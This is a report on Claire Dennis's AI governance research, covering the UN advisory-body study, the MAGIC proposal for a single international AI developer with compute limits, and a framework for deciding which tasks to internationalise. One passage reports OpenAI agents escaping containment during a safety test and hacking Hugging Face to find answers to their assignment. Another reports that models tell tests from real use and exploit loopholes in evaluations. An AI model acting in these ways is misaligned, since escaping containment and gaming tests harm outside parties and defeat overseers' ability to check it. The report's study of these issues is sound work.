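# Claire Dennis on what to internationalise in AI governance

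## Claire Dennis and the 2023 study of a UN role in governing AI

Claire Dennis is an American researcher who works on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the laws, standards and institutions through which societies steer the technology. In her papers on the subject, she and her co-authors examine which of the problems raised by AI need governance across borders, and what kind of body should provide it. Most regulation happens inside states. Internationalisation means moving a task from the national level to coordination between governments, common standards or a shared institution. This takes time and money and requires states to give up some sovereignty, so anyone who argues for it has to show what national rules cannot do alone.

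Dennis worked in diplomacy before AI governance. After a degree at George Washington University, she reported from Colombia for a year, joined the US State Department in 2018 and served as a consular officer in El Salvador, according to Princeton SPIA's *Claire Dennis*, a profile from her time at the university's school of public affairs. She earned her master's degree there and also worked as a consultant in the strategic planning unit of the UN Secretary-General's executive office. In 2023 she held a research fellowship at ERA, a Cambridge programme in AI safety and governance. She then held posts at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research (UNU-CPR); an author note in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) lists all three. According to ERA's *Alumni outcomes*,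 she has since moved to Microsoft, where she also works on AI governance. UNU-CPR's *Claire Dennis* page now labels her "Former Personnel", and as of November 2026 GovAI's *Team* page no longer lists her, though the Oxford Martin School's *Claire Dennis* page still lists her as a research affiliate.

Her first substantial answer to the question came out of the ERA fellowship. In *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) tried to set the agenda for an advisory body on AI that Secretary-General António Guterres had recently announced. The UN University, where Jason Hausenloy was at the time, published the paper in September 2023.

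The study concerns foundation models, which are AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, such as GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time. Frontier AI means the most capable models of a given period. There is no agreed test for it, so people often use compute, the computing power needed to train or run a model, because it is measurable and larger systems tend to be more capable. Training compute is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. A frontier training run takes more than a trillion trillion of them. Hausenloy and Dennis warned that compute could become a poorer guide as algorithms grow more efficient, but it remains in use. The work described in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) includes forecasts, meant to inform regulation, of how many models will pass various training-compute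 thresholds by 2028.

### Why worried developers keep building

By 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies had publicly warned that the technology could do enormous harm, while continuing to build it. Some observers suspected that they talked about extreme risk to advertise their products, win a seat in regulatory discussions or draw attention away from present harms such as misinformation. Hausenloy and Dennis thought these motives were unlikely to fully explain the warnings. Independent academics, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, had signed a statement voicing the same concern, and some founders had written about the danger years earlier, Shane Legg of DeepMind in 2011 and Sam Altman of OpenAI in 2015.

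Their own explanation is the "tragedy of the commons". On a shared pasture, a herder who adds one more animal keeps the whole gain and bears only a small part of the damage, so the herders together ruin a pasture that each of them wants to keep. In the AI case, the commons is society's capacity to benefit from the technology "without tipping into disaster". Institutions can adapt to new technology only at a limited speed, and every developer who presses ahead uses up some of that capacity. If one developer slows down, its rivals carry on, so it loses its place and society is hardly any safer. Restraint by one developer is therefore futile, even if it sincerely fears the outcome, and they conclude that only binding oversight of all developers can produce a slowdown.

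This explains how developers can sincerely worry about AI and still keep building it. However, it assumes that rivals would carry on at much the same pace if one developer paused, which Hausenloy and Dennis assert without measuring. A developer with a long lead might gain real time by pausing. More importantly for the question of internationalisation, the argument does not require an international overseer. If all the developers are in one country, that country's government can set the limit. Most of the leading developers were in the United States and the United Kingdom, and Hausenloy and Dennis concede that an arrangement among a few states could cover the vast majority of advanced AI operations. The case for a wider arrangement has to rest on the nature of the models and on who is exposed to them.

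They list ten features of AI models that make governance hard. Even developers cannot readily interpret how their trained models work, and some abilities are discovered late: months after the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, outside researchers got it to produce music by converting sounds into images. Evaluations, in which testers prompt a model to see what it can do, may expose a dangerous ability but cannot prove that none exists, and companies ran many of these tests on their own products. Anyone who holds a copy of a trained model can copy it again, send it across a border and remove its safeguards. Yet very few could train one, because the talent, hardware and data were concentrated in a handful of laboratories that relied on three large American cloud providers.

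The speed of AI progress makes all of this worse. The 2023 study puts the yearly growth in model capabilities at roughly 6 to 20 times, a figure taken from Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The figure combines three trends. The number of chips in a training run was growing 2 to 5 times a year, the speed of each chip was doubling every one to two years (a factor of about 1.4 to 2 a year), and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplying the low ends gives 2 × 1.4 × 2, or about 6, and multiplying the high ends gives 5 × 2 × 2, or 20. But this is the growth rate of the effective computing power behind a model, and the model's abilities need not rise in proportion. The broader claim about pace has held up better than the number. In 2025, researchers at GovAI found that language models had already crossed capability thresholds relevant to biological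 risk that experts had not expected until after 2030.

AI models are easy to copy, which is a reason for common rules, since strict rules in one country do little to protect its people once a developer elsewhere releases a model for download. But a few US firms do most of the training, so Washington can do more at that stage than any UN body. Hausenloy and Dennis argue that countries without AI developers bear the risks in full (their limited cybersecurity could not cope with large AI-enabled attacks, for instance) without the direct benefits that the United States enjoys. That is a reason to give them a voice. Whether it also justifies an international regulator is a separate question, which Hausenloy and Dennis address by examining the bodies that others had proposed to copy.

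### Four institutions that AI governance might copy

Altman and Guterres had both spoken in favour of an AI body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful to military uses. The model is attractive because AI and nuclear technology can both do great good and great harm, and because advanced AI chips, like uranium, come through a supply chain that a few countries dominate and that inspectors might track. Hausenloy and Dennis credit the agency with helping to hold the number of nuclear-armed states to nine while 33 countries developed nuclear power, though these totals do not show how much was due to the agency rather than to alliances and deterrence.

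Their main objection is that inspectors need an agreed standard, and AI had none. Inspectors would also have difficulty getting access to data centres, and model evaluations come only after the developer has built the system. Only a few dozen leading experts were running such evaluations. The IAEA's coordinated research projects take one to two years to produce results, by which time the state of the art in AI would have moved on. The agency also deals with states, whereas companies build the models. The United States would probably want its own regulators in place before it submitted to foreign ones.

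CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is the example of joint research. People who call for a "CERN for AI" may mean a shared safety research centre, which would pool money, computing power and staff to make models developed elsewhere safer. Or they may mean a single laboratory with the exclusive right to do frontier research. Dennis and her co-authors doubt this second idea, to which Dennis returned a month later, because profit-seeking rivals have little incentive to join. They object to the safety centre because CERN does not govern its field. Its founding states built it because none of them could do advanced nuclear physics alone, and it never stopped anyone else from building an accelerator. AI companies already have the means to do their own research. A central laboratory might also draw scarce safety researchers away from other work and narrow the range of approaches, so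 Dennis and her co-authors would prefer a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency that sets aviation standards under the Chicago Convention, a treaty that almost every country has joined. It leaves enforcement to national authorities, which makes it easier for powerful states to accept, and it spares small countries the work of devising their own safety rules. Its standards also have some force because states can refuse flights from countries that don't meet them. States could conceivably do the same with AI services from uncertified countries.

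Applying the ICAO model to AI, however, would require a new global treaty, which Dennis and her co-authors thought extraordinarily difficult to achieve. They also noted that ICAO takes about two years on average to adopt a standard, while frontier models become outdated in one. This is a strong objection to standards that set technical limits. It is a weaker objection to standards that set procedures, such as a duty to test a model before release and report the results, because these can outlast the models they first covered. The co-authors also objected that ICAO deals mostly with the certification and operation of aircraft whose engineering is well understood, while much of the risk from frontier AI arises during research and development, before there is a product to certify.

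That leaves the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists collect and assess the published research on climate change. The panel does not regulate, and its authority rests on the rigour of this work. A counterpart for AI could keep a register of existing models, forecast trends and explain the technology to governments in plain terms. It could win more trust in China and in developing countries than a Western body would. It would also be cheap. The IPCC's proposed budget for 2022 was about $6 million, and Hausenloy and Dennis expected an AI panel to need a similar sum.

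They judged this, in a scaled-down form, the most promising first step. The choice makes sense because inspection and binding standards both require some agreement about which systems are dangerous and how to tell, while a scientific panel can start without that agreement and help produce it. The UN has since created such a panel, and its first report informed the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in 2026 (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

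The study acknowledged the weaknesses of a panel. A panel cannot compel anyone. Climate science reached consensus long before governments acted on it, and AI may allow less time. Governments that own the process can water down its findings. AI researchers already disagreed about the extreme risks, and a panel would compete with national regulators for the few experts available. It would also depend on companies that rarely disclose much about their data, compute or models. Climate scientists have less of this difficulty because they can measure the atmosphere without anyone's permission.

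### Norms before regulation

They were similarly cautious about the UN as a whole, and wanted it to build norms and consensus and leave technical regulation for later. The UN had done this before with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which set limits on weapons in space. States have largely respected those limits under diplomatic and political pressure. The UN is also the one forum where every country has a seat.

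The UN's technical resources were thin. Hausenloy and Dennis cite a count in which 2 per cent of UN agendas between 1980 and 2015 concerned science and technology, while 83 per cent concerned human rights, development, security and governance. Enforcement was weaker still, because the advanced chips needed for training were on sale around the world and no one was tracking them. They feared that an institution launched without concrete means of influence would distract from national regulation, and that if it overreached, the states and companies that mattered most would ignore it.

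Another difficulty is that the UN's members are states, while companies build the AI models. Hausenloy and Dennis do not think this rules out a UN role, since private firms also emit most carbon dioxide and the UN has still assembled a working set of climate agreements. As an example of how to involve companies, they cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1980s agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. DuPont and other manufacturers supplied expertise on substitutes and their cost. They also lobbied for longer deadlines, and the complete phase-out took more than a decade.

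*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws a different conclusion from the mismatch between states and companies. It urges the United States to concentrate on domestic governance, designed so that other countries can adopt it later, and argues that private governance organisations are the most likely route to international cooperation because they can operate across borders more easily than governments. The two positions are similar on timing, since Hausenloy and Dennis also wanted practices to be shown to work in several countries before they were written into an international agreement. They differ on the role of countries with no AI industry, which would receive finished rules under the American plan but help decide how much risk is acceptable under the UN plan.

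The UN plan also conflicts with the case for it. According to the commons argument, only binding oversight can stop the race, but the plan offers a body that binds no one. The authors answer that building norms gains time while regulators learn the technology. Yet they cite Bengio's view that human-level AI might be only a few years away, and they expect binding international governance to need years of trust-building. If both estimates are right, norms would have to change developers' behaviour well before any regulator could, and the commons argument gives little reason to expect that.

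### Ostrom's eight steps

To turn this into advice, they borrow from Elinor Ostrom, the Nobel laureate who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems without exhausting them. They derive eight steps from her work and base a recommendation to the advisory body on each.

Ostrom's list begins with defining the resource and the people who depend on it. For Hausenloy and Dennis, the resource is society's capacity to absorb AI safely, and the people are all present and future generations. They conclude from this that the advisory body should concentrate on extreme risks and on keeping humans in control, starting at the research stage. The priority is clear, but the definition of the resource is looser than the method needs. Nobody can say how much of that capacity is left or what share of it a given training run uses, whereas a fishing community can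 estimate its stock and see who has taken too much.

The authors also wanted broad participation, because people follow rules more willingly if they helped to write them. They would start with the United States and China, which have by far the most leverage, and have the advisory body hold consultations in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe on what risks and what pace of development the world should accept. On their most ambitious timetable, this would lead to a draft Universal Declaration on AI at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024. They also called for a halt to the open release of frontier models until there was a globally acceptable system for taking such risks, and advised against widening access to frontier development. Poorer countries would therefore gain a say and a share of the benefits but not the ability to build the most capable systems, which some of them might well consider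 a poor bargain.

Regulators would begin monitoring by tracking the chips used for frontier training, and would require anyone using large amounts of computing infrastructure to show that their models meet high standards of safety and security. National authorities would develop the technical capacity, and the UN would help spread methods that worked, for example through the International Organization for Standardization. The remaining steps divide the work in the same way. Rules should fit national circumstances, and the UN should offer to mediate disputes among companies and states. Industry should take part under safeguards against regulatory capture, and regional partnerships should test arrangements before others adopt them.

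For sanctions, the UN would draft model legislation and member states would impose the penalties: fines tied to revenue that rise until the company complies, bans on illegal services, legal liability for harm, and export controls on computing hardware for repeat offenders. A company that sells worldwide would have reason to fear losing many markets at once, so even countries without AI developers could put pressure on it. But only the few states that dominate the chip supply chain could make export controls work, and the most important of them, the United States, is also home to most of the companies the controls would punish.

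## The October 2023 proposal for a single international developer of advanced AI

The UN study put off binding control of AI. A month after its publication, Hausenloy and Dennis joined Andrea Miotti of the AI company Conjecture to describe what such control might look like. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed one international laboratory with the sole right to develop advanced AI, while its member states would ban such work everywhere else. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a contested term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual or economic tasks. The paper does not settle the definition of AGI, but in practice it draws the line at an amount of training compute. All three contributed equally, so no part of the proposal can be attributed to Dennis alone.

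Hausenloy and Dennis trace the call for a multilateral project to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in 2017. They also mention "The Island", Ian Hogarth's thought experiment in which one secure facility builds advanced AI and all other development is illegal. Hogarth chaired the British government's taskforce on foundation models.

### Why testing finished models comes too late

Several proposals of the time relied on auditing a model after its developer had built it. The MAGIC paper argues that this is insufficient because a system may improve rapidly during training and become dangerous before anyone tests it. It notes that governments regulate biological weapons without waiting for someone to engineer them. It therefore calls for constant oversight of training, with the means to abort a run at the first signs of a dangerous ability, and concludes that this requires a monopoly.

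A 2026 incident gives some support to the worry about timing, because the damage happened during a safety test. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during the exercise and hacked the AI firm Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

But early oversight does not require a single developer. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that companies submit a risk assessment before each frontier training run and, eventually, wait for a regulator's approval. Several competing laboratories could work under such a system. A monopoly would also end the race between them. *Taking control* (2023), by Miotti and Akash Wasil, explicitly argues that a global cap on everyone else's compute would let the consortium do its research without competing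 against anyone. A laboratory with no rivals can stop when its staff are worried without falling behind, which no company could do according to the commons argument in the UN study.

### Four features and what they cost

Only the consortium could train models above a set amount of compute, and the authors expect this privilege to attract the best researchers. They chose compute because chips are physical and easy to detect, and because every AI design needs them. They concede, as the UN study had, that better algorithms may make compute a poorer guide to a model's ability, in which case a fixed limit would let more dangerous models through. They therefore propose lowering the limit over time, but each reduction would bring more people under the ban. In 2023 the compute researcher Lennart Heim estimated that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble enough chips for a state-of-the-art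 model. If the limit kept falling, it would eventually cover universities and small firms, which are far harder to monitor.

The laboratory would put safety before speed. Researchers would start with models at about the level of GPT-4 and look for designs that people can interpret and whose abilities have known bounds. One candidate, "cognitive emulation", mimics human reasoning so that the system's limits are predictable. The researchers would first try to build provably safe models as capable as existing ones, then increase capabilities slowly, and stop whenever they could not prove safety.

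The MAGIC paper admits that this carries a "safety tax". Safer designs may take longer to develop and be less capable, and customers in an open market would prefer the unsafe ones. The paper also admits to having little empirical evidence that such designs work. Success could be dangerous too, because a technique that gets the same ability out of a smaller opaque model could make the largest models much stronger if it leaked. The safety tax helps the case for a monopoly, since a slower and safer design can survive only if nobody is free to sell the faster one. The demand for proof is more troubling, because the UN study had pointed out that tests cannot establish the absence of a dangerous ability, and the MAGIC paper mentions formal proofs of a model's limits only as a topic for research.

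Security would be extreme. The sensitive computers would not be connected to the internet. Staff would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and face prison for disclosing secrets. The authors suggest a neutral site in a country like Singapore, which has strong relations with both the United States and China. They cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that secrets can be kept, since the US military concealed it from 1942 to 1946 although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But the precedent is weakened by the project's employment of Klaus Fuchs, one of many Soviet spies, as Belfield recalls. Rival states are among those the consortium would most need to keep out.

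The authors themselves name slower research as a drawback. They would accept the small network of laboratories that the UN study had preferred, at some loss of security and control. Belfield expects recruitment to suffer badly under the kind of security that governments use for secret work, which can mean small windowless rooms, a ban on personal devices and having to get permission to travel. That makes it harder to believe that the consortium would attract the world's best researchers.

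Finally, the project would be collective. The United States and China might champion it, but it would have to commit early to letting every other country join. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results that are easy to pass on, such as extensions of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Because wide membership conflicts with secrecy, the proposal would have many countries join the ban but only a small group of vetted scientists do the research. This could work in principle, but most members would have to give up frontier AI in exchange for a share of benefits that nobody has yet defined, from a laboratory they could not inspect freely.

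### How the ban would work

The proposal includes two limits, both measured in FLOP. A training run that reached the lower "Frontier Threshold" would come under mandatory national oversight, with closer monitoring, strict reporting and regular audits. A run that reached the higher "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal by default.

Signatory states would make cloud companies block training runs above a set size. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10^24 FLOP for this limit but give no figure for the Frontier Threshold. Cloud companies already track the size of training runs for ordinary business reasons, so Hausenloy and colleagues see no need for new monitoring inside each country. This is too optimistic where the developer owns the data centre, because a company such as Google would have to block its own runs. Belfield describes an outside check for such cases. An auditor sends a cryptographic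 challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

States would also verify one another's enforcement, as under the proposed nuclear-style agency. The proposal mentions physical access to data centres and tests of finished models, both of which the UN study had found inadequate a month earlier.

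To make the ban last, members would then have to control the hardware. They would build a "chip directory" and restrict exports of chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed outside or broke the rules. Belfield's more detailed registry proposal could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Each chip would have an identity number, and the last recorded holder would be responsible if it disappeared. Such a registry looks feasible while so few companies make and buy the best chips, but it would be less effective against a model that someone has already trained and copied.

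Under the proposal, the process could begin with domestic moratoriums in the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced AI development. These national bans would become the basis of an international treaty that would create MAGIC. An American ban would stop most of the leading rivals at once, which is a clear advantage over restraint by a single company. But Chinese developers could continue, and a government that went first would have to accept that risk before any treaty existed.

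### What a limit of 10^24 FLOP allows

A common rule of thumb for language models puts training compute at

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

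Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which MAGIC's rule allows. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than six times the limit. A model of this size reaches the limit at about 2.4 trillion tokens. Both versions take up the same space on a disk, so an inspector would need records of the training run to tell them apart. A developer might also stop just below the limit and later resume training under the name of a new run, unless the law counted all the compute ever used to train the model.

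The limit would also have to halve each year to hold abilities constant if algorithms become twice as efficient each year, as the UN study estimated. It would fall from 10^24 in October 2023 to 1.25 × 10^23 by October 2026, and the model trained on 2 trillion tokens would become illegal within the first year.

The limit was strict even in 2023. Belfield puts GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 times the limit, so the ban would have covered training another model like it, even though GPT-4 was already on sale. Under the proposal, narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, could continue as before.

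Governments have since set much higher thresholds, and crossing them brings duties such as risk assessment and reporting rather than a ban. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and California's frontier AI law of 2025 applies above 10^26. Both are Frontier Thresholds in MAGIC's terms, yet both lie above the level at which MAGIC would forbid training. Frontier runs have also grown since 2023. Writing in 2024, Belfield thought a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP possible by 2030. Steady growth from GPT-4 to that point would put a leading run in 2026 at roughly 10^27, a thousand times MAGIC's limit, though this is a projection and not a count of actual runs. A government that adopted the 2023 limit today would be requiring developers to go back to much smaller training runs, whereas in 2023 the limit would have been closer to a halt on further growth.

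### Five objections from the same year

The UN study had already described this laboratory, including its exclusivity, safe designs, high security and shared benefits. Hausenloy and Dennis thought an effective version would reduce risk more than a shared safety centre would, but they gave five reasons why any "CERN for AI" would probably fall short. The MAGIC paper cites the study but does not address the five reasons individually.

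The proposal deals best with model mismatch, the complaint that CERN does not govern its field, because it would ban advanced AI development outside MAGIC. It does not answer the other half of the complaint, that the leading AI companies, unlike CERN's founders, have no need to pool their resources.

The MAGIC paper only partly answers the objection about proliferation. Hausenloy and Dennis had warned that frontier AI might run on consumer hardware by the time a shared facility was operating. Chip controls and a falling compute limit would delay this, but the paper accepts that such a limit may one day become unworkable. It simply agrees with the earlier study about the limits of centralisation.

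The practical problems with a safety centre were that it would draw safety researchers away from other work, have poor access to companies' models, and depend on the consent of developers and the United States. A monopoly like MAGIC changes the first two, since frontier safety researchers would have few other places to work and the consortium would train its own models. But it depends much more on American consent, because the United States would have to close down its leading companies' frontier work rather than only cooperate.

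Misaligned incentives are the hardest obstacle to overcome, since the developers are profit-seeking rivals. MAGIC relies on compelling companies and sharing benefits with states. The shared benefits give countries without an AI industry a reason to join, but the leading country has much more to lose. The proposal cites the Montreal Protocol, but industry had a workable substitute to sell then, while the safe architectures that would replace today's models do not yet exist.

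The MAGIC paper explicitly does not address the political feasibility of a moratorium or the laws needed to enforce one, so the most important objections, about American consent and incentives, go unanswered. It presents MAGIC as one possible scenario that could coexist with a scientific panel or an auditing body. This distant arrangement is therefore compatible with the other paper's proposals for what the UN could do within a year.

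### Later plans for a joint project or a ban

Belfield cites MAGIC among earlier discussions of an international AI project and proposes a narrower one as the last of four institutions that could build on each other. National rules triggered by training compute would come first. An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor them, and a Secure Chips Agreement would deny advanced chips to states that refused to take part. Finally, the United States, its allies and the major companies could pool their frontier training in a partnership like the one that built the F-35 fighter, in which Washington would make the main decisions. Belfield considers a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable" because frontier AI is so militarily valuable and so tempting to steal.

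Belfield also ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including legitimacy and safety, but second on security and last on feasibility. Though these are one researcher's judgements, the feasibility ranking is discouraging for MAGIC, which would need a much wider coalition.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, addresses the incentive problem. Its proposed project is modelled on Intelsat, the international body founded to own a global satellite network. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and eight other founding members (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries in good standing, and other states and companies could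 buy the rest. Members would need the project's approval to train a model above 10^27 FLOP outside it. All the founders would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and half of the data centres would be in the United States.

The argument for a single international developer is that a coalition could pause for some months at a critical point, which a company with close rivals could not do, and that no single country would control superintelligence. The drawbacks Forethought lists are bureaucracy, concentrated power and the greater difficulty of keeping secrets among many partners. The United States would gain money, talent and a secure supply of chips. If it preferred to go alone, the other founders could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines. Forethought admits that many such demands are far from likely at present, and expects them to become plausible only if governments believe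 that AGI is close.

The proposal limits American power less than it appears to. Votes are proportional to equity, and major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. Companies may buy shares but cannot vote. If companies bought all of the 23 per cent on offer and those shares were excluded from the vote count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, just over two-thirds. The main proposal also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty attached to it omits that condition.

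The difference in purpose matters more than the difference in voting rules. Forethought's project would hire existing companies, fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt, and eventually build superintelligence. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage also imagines a growing coalition of companies and countries that takes AI well beyond human level. MAGIC, by contrast, would try to slow the technology down until someone found a safe way to build it.

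In the United States, members of Congress have pushed for a ban without proposing a joint laboratory. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar sponsored the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently forbid superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has rules in place, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere. A national ban followed by diplomacy is close to the route sketched in the MAGIC proposal, which the summary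 does not mention.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Gary Marcus opposed the bill. The UN study had cited his 2017 call for a multilateral project. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a pause, even of several years, may be necessary, but rejects a permanent ban by one country alone.

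The bill also sets its limit differently, since the sponsors' summary contains no compute threshold. It defines superintelligence by what a system can do, including matching or exceeding human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. In a critical opinion piece for Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen quotes a further clause against systems with any of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors say today's models can already automate such research, so Schlangen argues that the bill would outlaw AI now in use. Casar has since called for a narrower "skinny bill" in the new Congress against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI.

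A limit on abilities covers systems that a limit on compute misses, such as a small model with much better algorithms. But a regulator can calculate the FLOP of a planned training run in advance, while developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. Under a ban based on abilities, developers could therefore discover that a model is prohibited only after training it, which is the problem MAGIC was meant to prevent.

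## The 2024 framework for deciding what needs international governance

MAGIC would have placed nearly everything about frontier AI under one international arrangement. A year later, Dennis led a larger group that considered the tasks of AI governance one at a time and asked which ones states have good reason to share. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that international cooperation is complex and costly, and that some AI issues do not need it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the seventeen-author paper in November 2024. Other partners included GovAI, the Institute for Law and AI and SaferAI, according to a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, which was also involved (*What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*).

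The authors examine nine policy areas using four factors, each of which gives states a reason to want common governance.

### Four reasons to govern across borders

A cross-border externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside the country where an AI system is built or regulated. A government tends to weigh the costs and benefits to its own people and neglect the rest. For instance, lenient rules on voice-cloning software may suit the country that sells it, while fraudsters use it to telephone pensioners in other countries. Suppose a safeguard would cost the developer's country 10 units and prevent harm worth 6 at home and 20 abroad. The world would gain 16 overall, but the country would lose 4, so it would have no selfish reason to require the safeguard.

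Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to a country with looser rules to escape stricter ones. *AI regulation* models it as a three-step game between a government and technology companies. The government decides whether to regulate, the companies comply or try to evade the rules, and the government then tolerates some evasion or extends its rules across borders. In one possible outcome, the government doesn't regulate at all because it expects companies to leave. How much this matters depends on how easily the activity can move. A developer can rent computers abroad within days but can't relocate a thousand researchers that quickly.

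Governance capacity is the expertise, money and institutions a state has for regulating AI, and it varies widely. A country may pass a sensible law but have nobody who can test whether a model complies with it. Weak capacity in one country can also harm others if criminals operate from there. The United Nations University suggests that states align their laws with international technical standards, which would help small regulators much as ICAO's standards do in aviation. Uneven capacity is a reason for assistance as much as for common rules.

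The last factor is interoperability, the ability of different countries' rules, standards and technical systems to work together. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes technical interoperability, in which systems connect to one another, from regulatory interoperability, in which governments deliberately make their rules overlap. *Position* (2026) points out that without interoperability, one country may classify a system as low risk and another as high risk, so the developer has to pay for duplicate assessments. The rules need not be identical, though. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge uses the term "functional equivalence" for different institutional approaches that achieve similar outcomes, and governments could recognise one another's assessments on that basis.

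*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the same four problems in the same order, as ones that countries find harder to handle without strong international coordination, and cites only the 2024 paper for the list. This has brought the framework before an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. But it does not independently confirm the framework, because Stephen Clare, the 2024 paper's second author, was a lead writer of the report, and Malcolm Murray, another co-author of the paper, led one of the report's chapters.

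### Nine areas and their ratings

Dennis and colleagues find strong benefits from internationalisation in five areas and lower or mixed benefits in four. The ratings in the table are theirs. The grouping of areas under data, compute or models, the choice of which of their four factors apply to each area, and the reasons that follow are this report's interpretation.

| Policy area | What it covers | Factors that seem to matter most | Benefit of internationalising |
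|---|---|---|---|
| **Data** | | | |
| Data privacy | How companies collect and use personal information | All four, but states disagree about the aim | Lower or mixed |
| Data provenance | Records of where training data came from and on what terms | Externalities, interoperability | Lower or mixed |
| **Compute** | | | |
| Compute-provider oversight | Duties on companies that rent out computing power | Arbitrage, externalities, interoperability | Strong |
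| Chip distribution | Who may obtain advanced AI chips | Externalities, arbitrage | Lower or mixed |
| **Models** | | | |
| Content provenance | Marks or records that show whether AI made an image, text or recording | Externalities, interoperability | Strong |
| Model evaluations | Tests of what a model can do and how it behaves | Capacity, interoperability, externalities | Strong |
| Incident monitoring | Collecting and sharing reports of failures and misuse | Externalities, capacity, interoperability | Strong |
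| Risk management protocols | Procedures for finding, assessing and reducing risks | Arbitrage, interoperability | Strong |
| Bias mitigation | Reducing unfair treatment of groups of people | Capacity, interoperability | Lower or mixed |

International rules on data privacy would be hard to agree on, even though personal data crosses borders constantly and companies can process it wherever the law is lenient. States disagree about how much privacy people should have, especially from their own governments, and many would be reluctant to rewrite their privacy laws. The data sets behind AI are large and often global, as Aaronson (2024) notes, yet international negotiations over data have made little progress. Data provenance poses a similar problem. A shared format for recording sources would help, but whether a developer needed permission to use a book or a photograph depends largely on national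 law.

Content provenance has a similar name but concerns a model's outputs. A developer can attach a hidden watermark or a signed record to an AI-generated image, but this is useful only if the platform or phone that receives the image can read it. A fake made in one country can also circulate in all the others, so a common standard becomes more useful to each country as others adopt it. Privacy law is different because a country can protect its residents to some extent whatever its neighbours do.

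Model evaluations benefit from cooperation because good evaluators are scarce. If one institute competently tests whether a model can help with cyberattacks, many governments can use the result, including those that could not have run the test. But relying on a single test carries some danger. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a flaw in a shared test could mislead every government that relies on it. Having several independent testers use common methods would reduce this danger.

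Risk management protocols set out how a developer should look for risks and respond to them. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated their own frameworks for frontier AI, which differ in the risks they cover and in what triggers action. A common minimum would let governments compare them and make it harder for a company to seek out the weakest version. But Bengio and colleagues say there is still limited evidence that any of these practices work in the real world. Like the speed of AI progress, this is a reason to standardise procedures before technical limits.

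Incident reports are worth sharing because there are so few models. When hospitals and banks in many countries rely on the same model, a fault that one of them discovers is probably present in the others. Bias is more local. A system that screens job applicants may discriminate in any country, but national law decides which groups to protect and what counts as unfair, and a national authority can act against the employer. Bias can still cross borders, because a foreign developer may have introduced it in training. That may be why the framework describes the benefits in the weaker group as lower or mixed rather than dismissing them.

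### Why compute providers and chips come out differently

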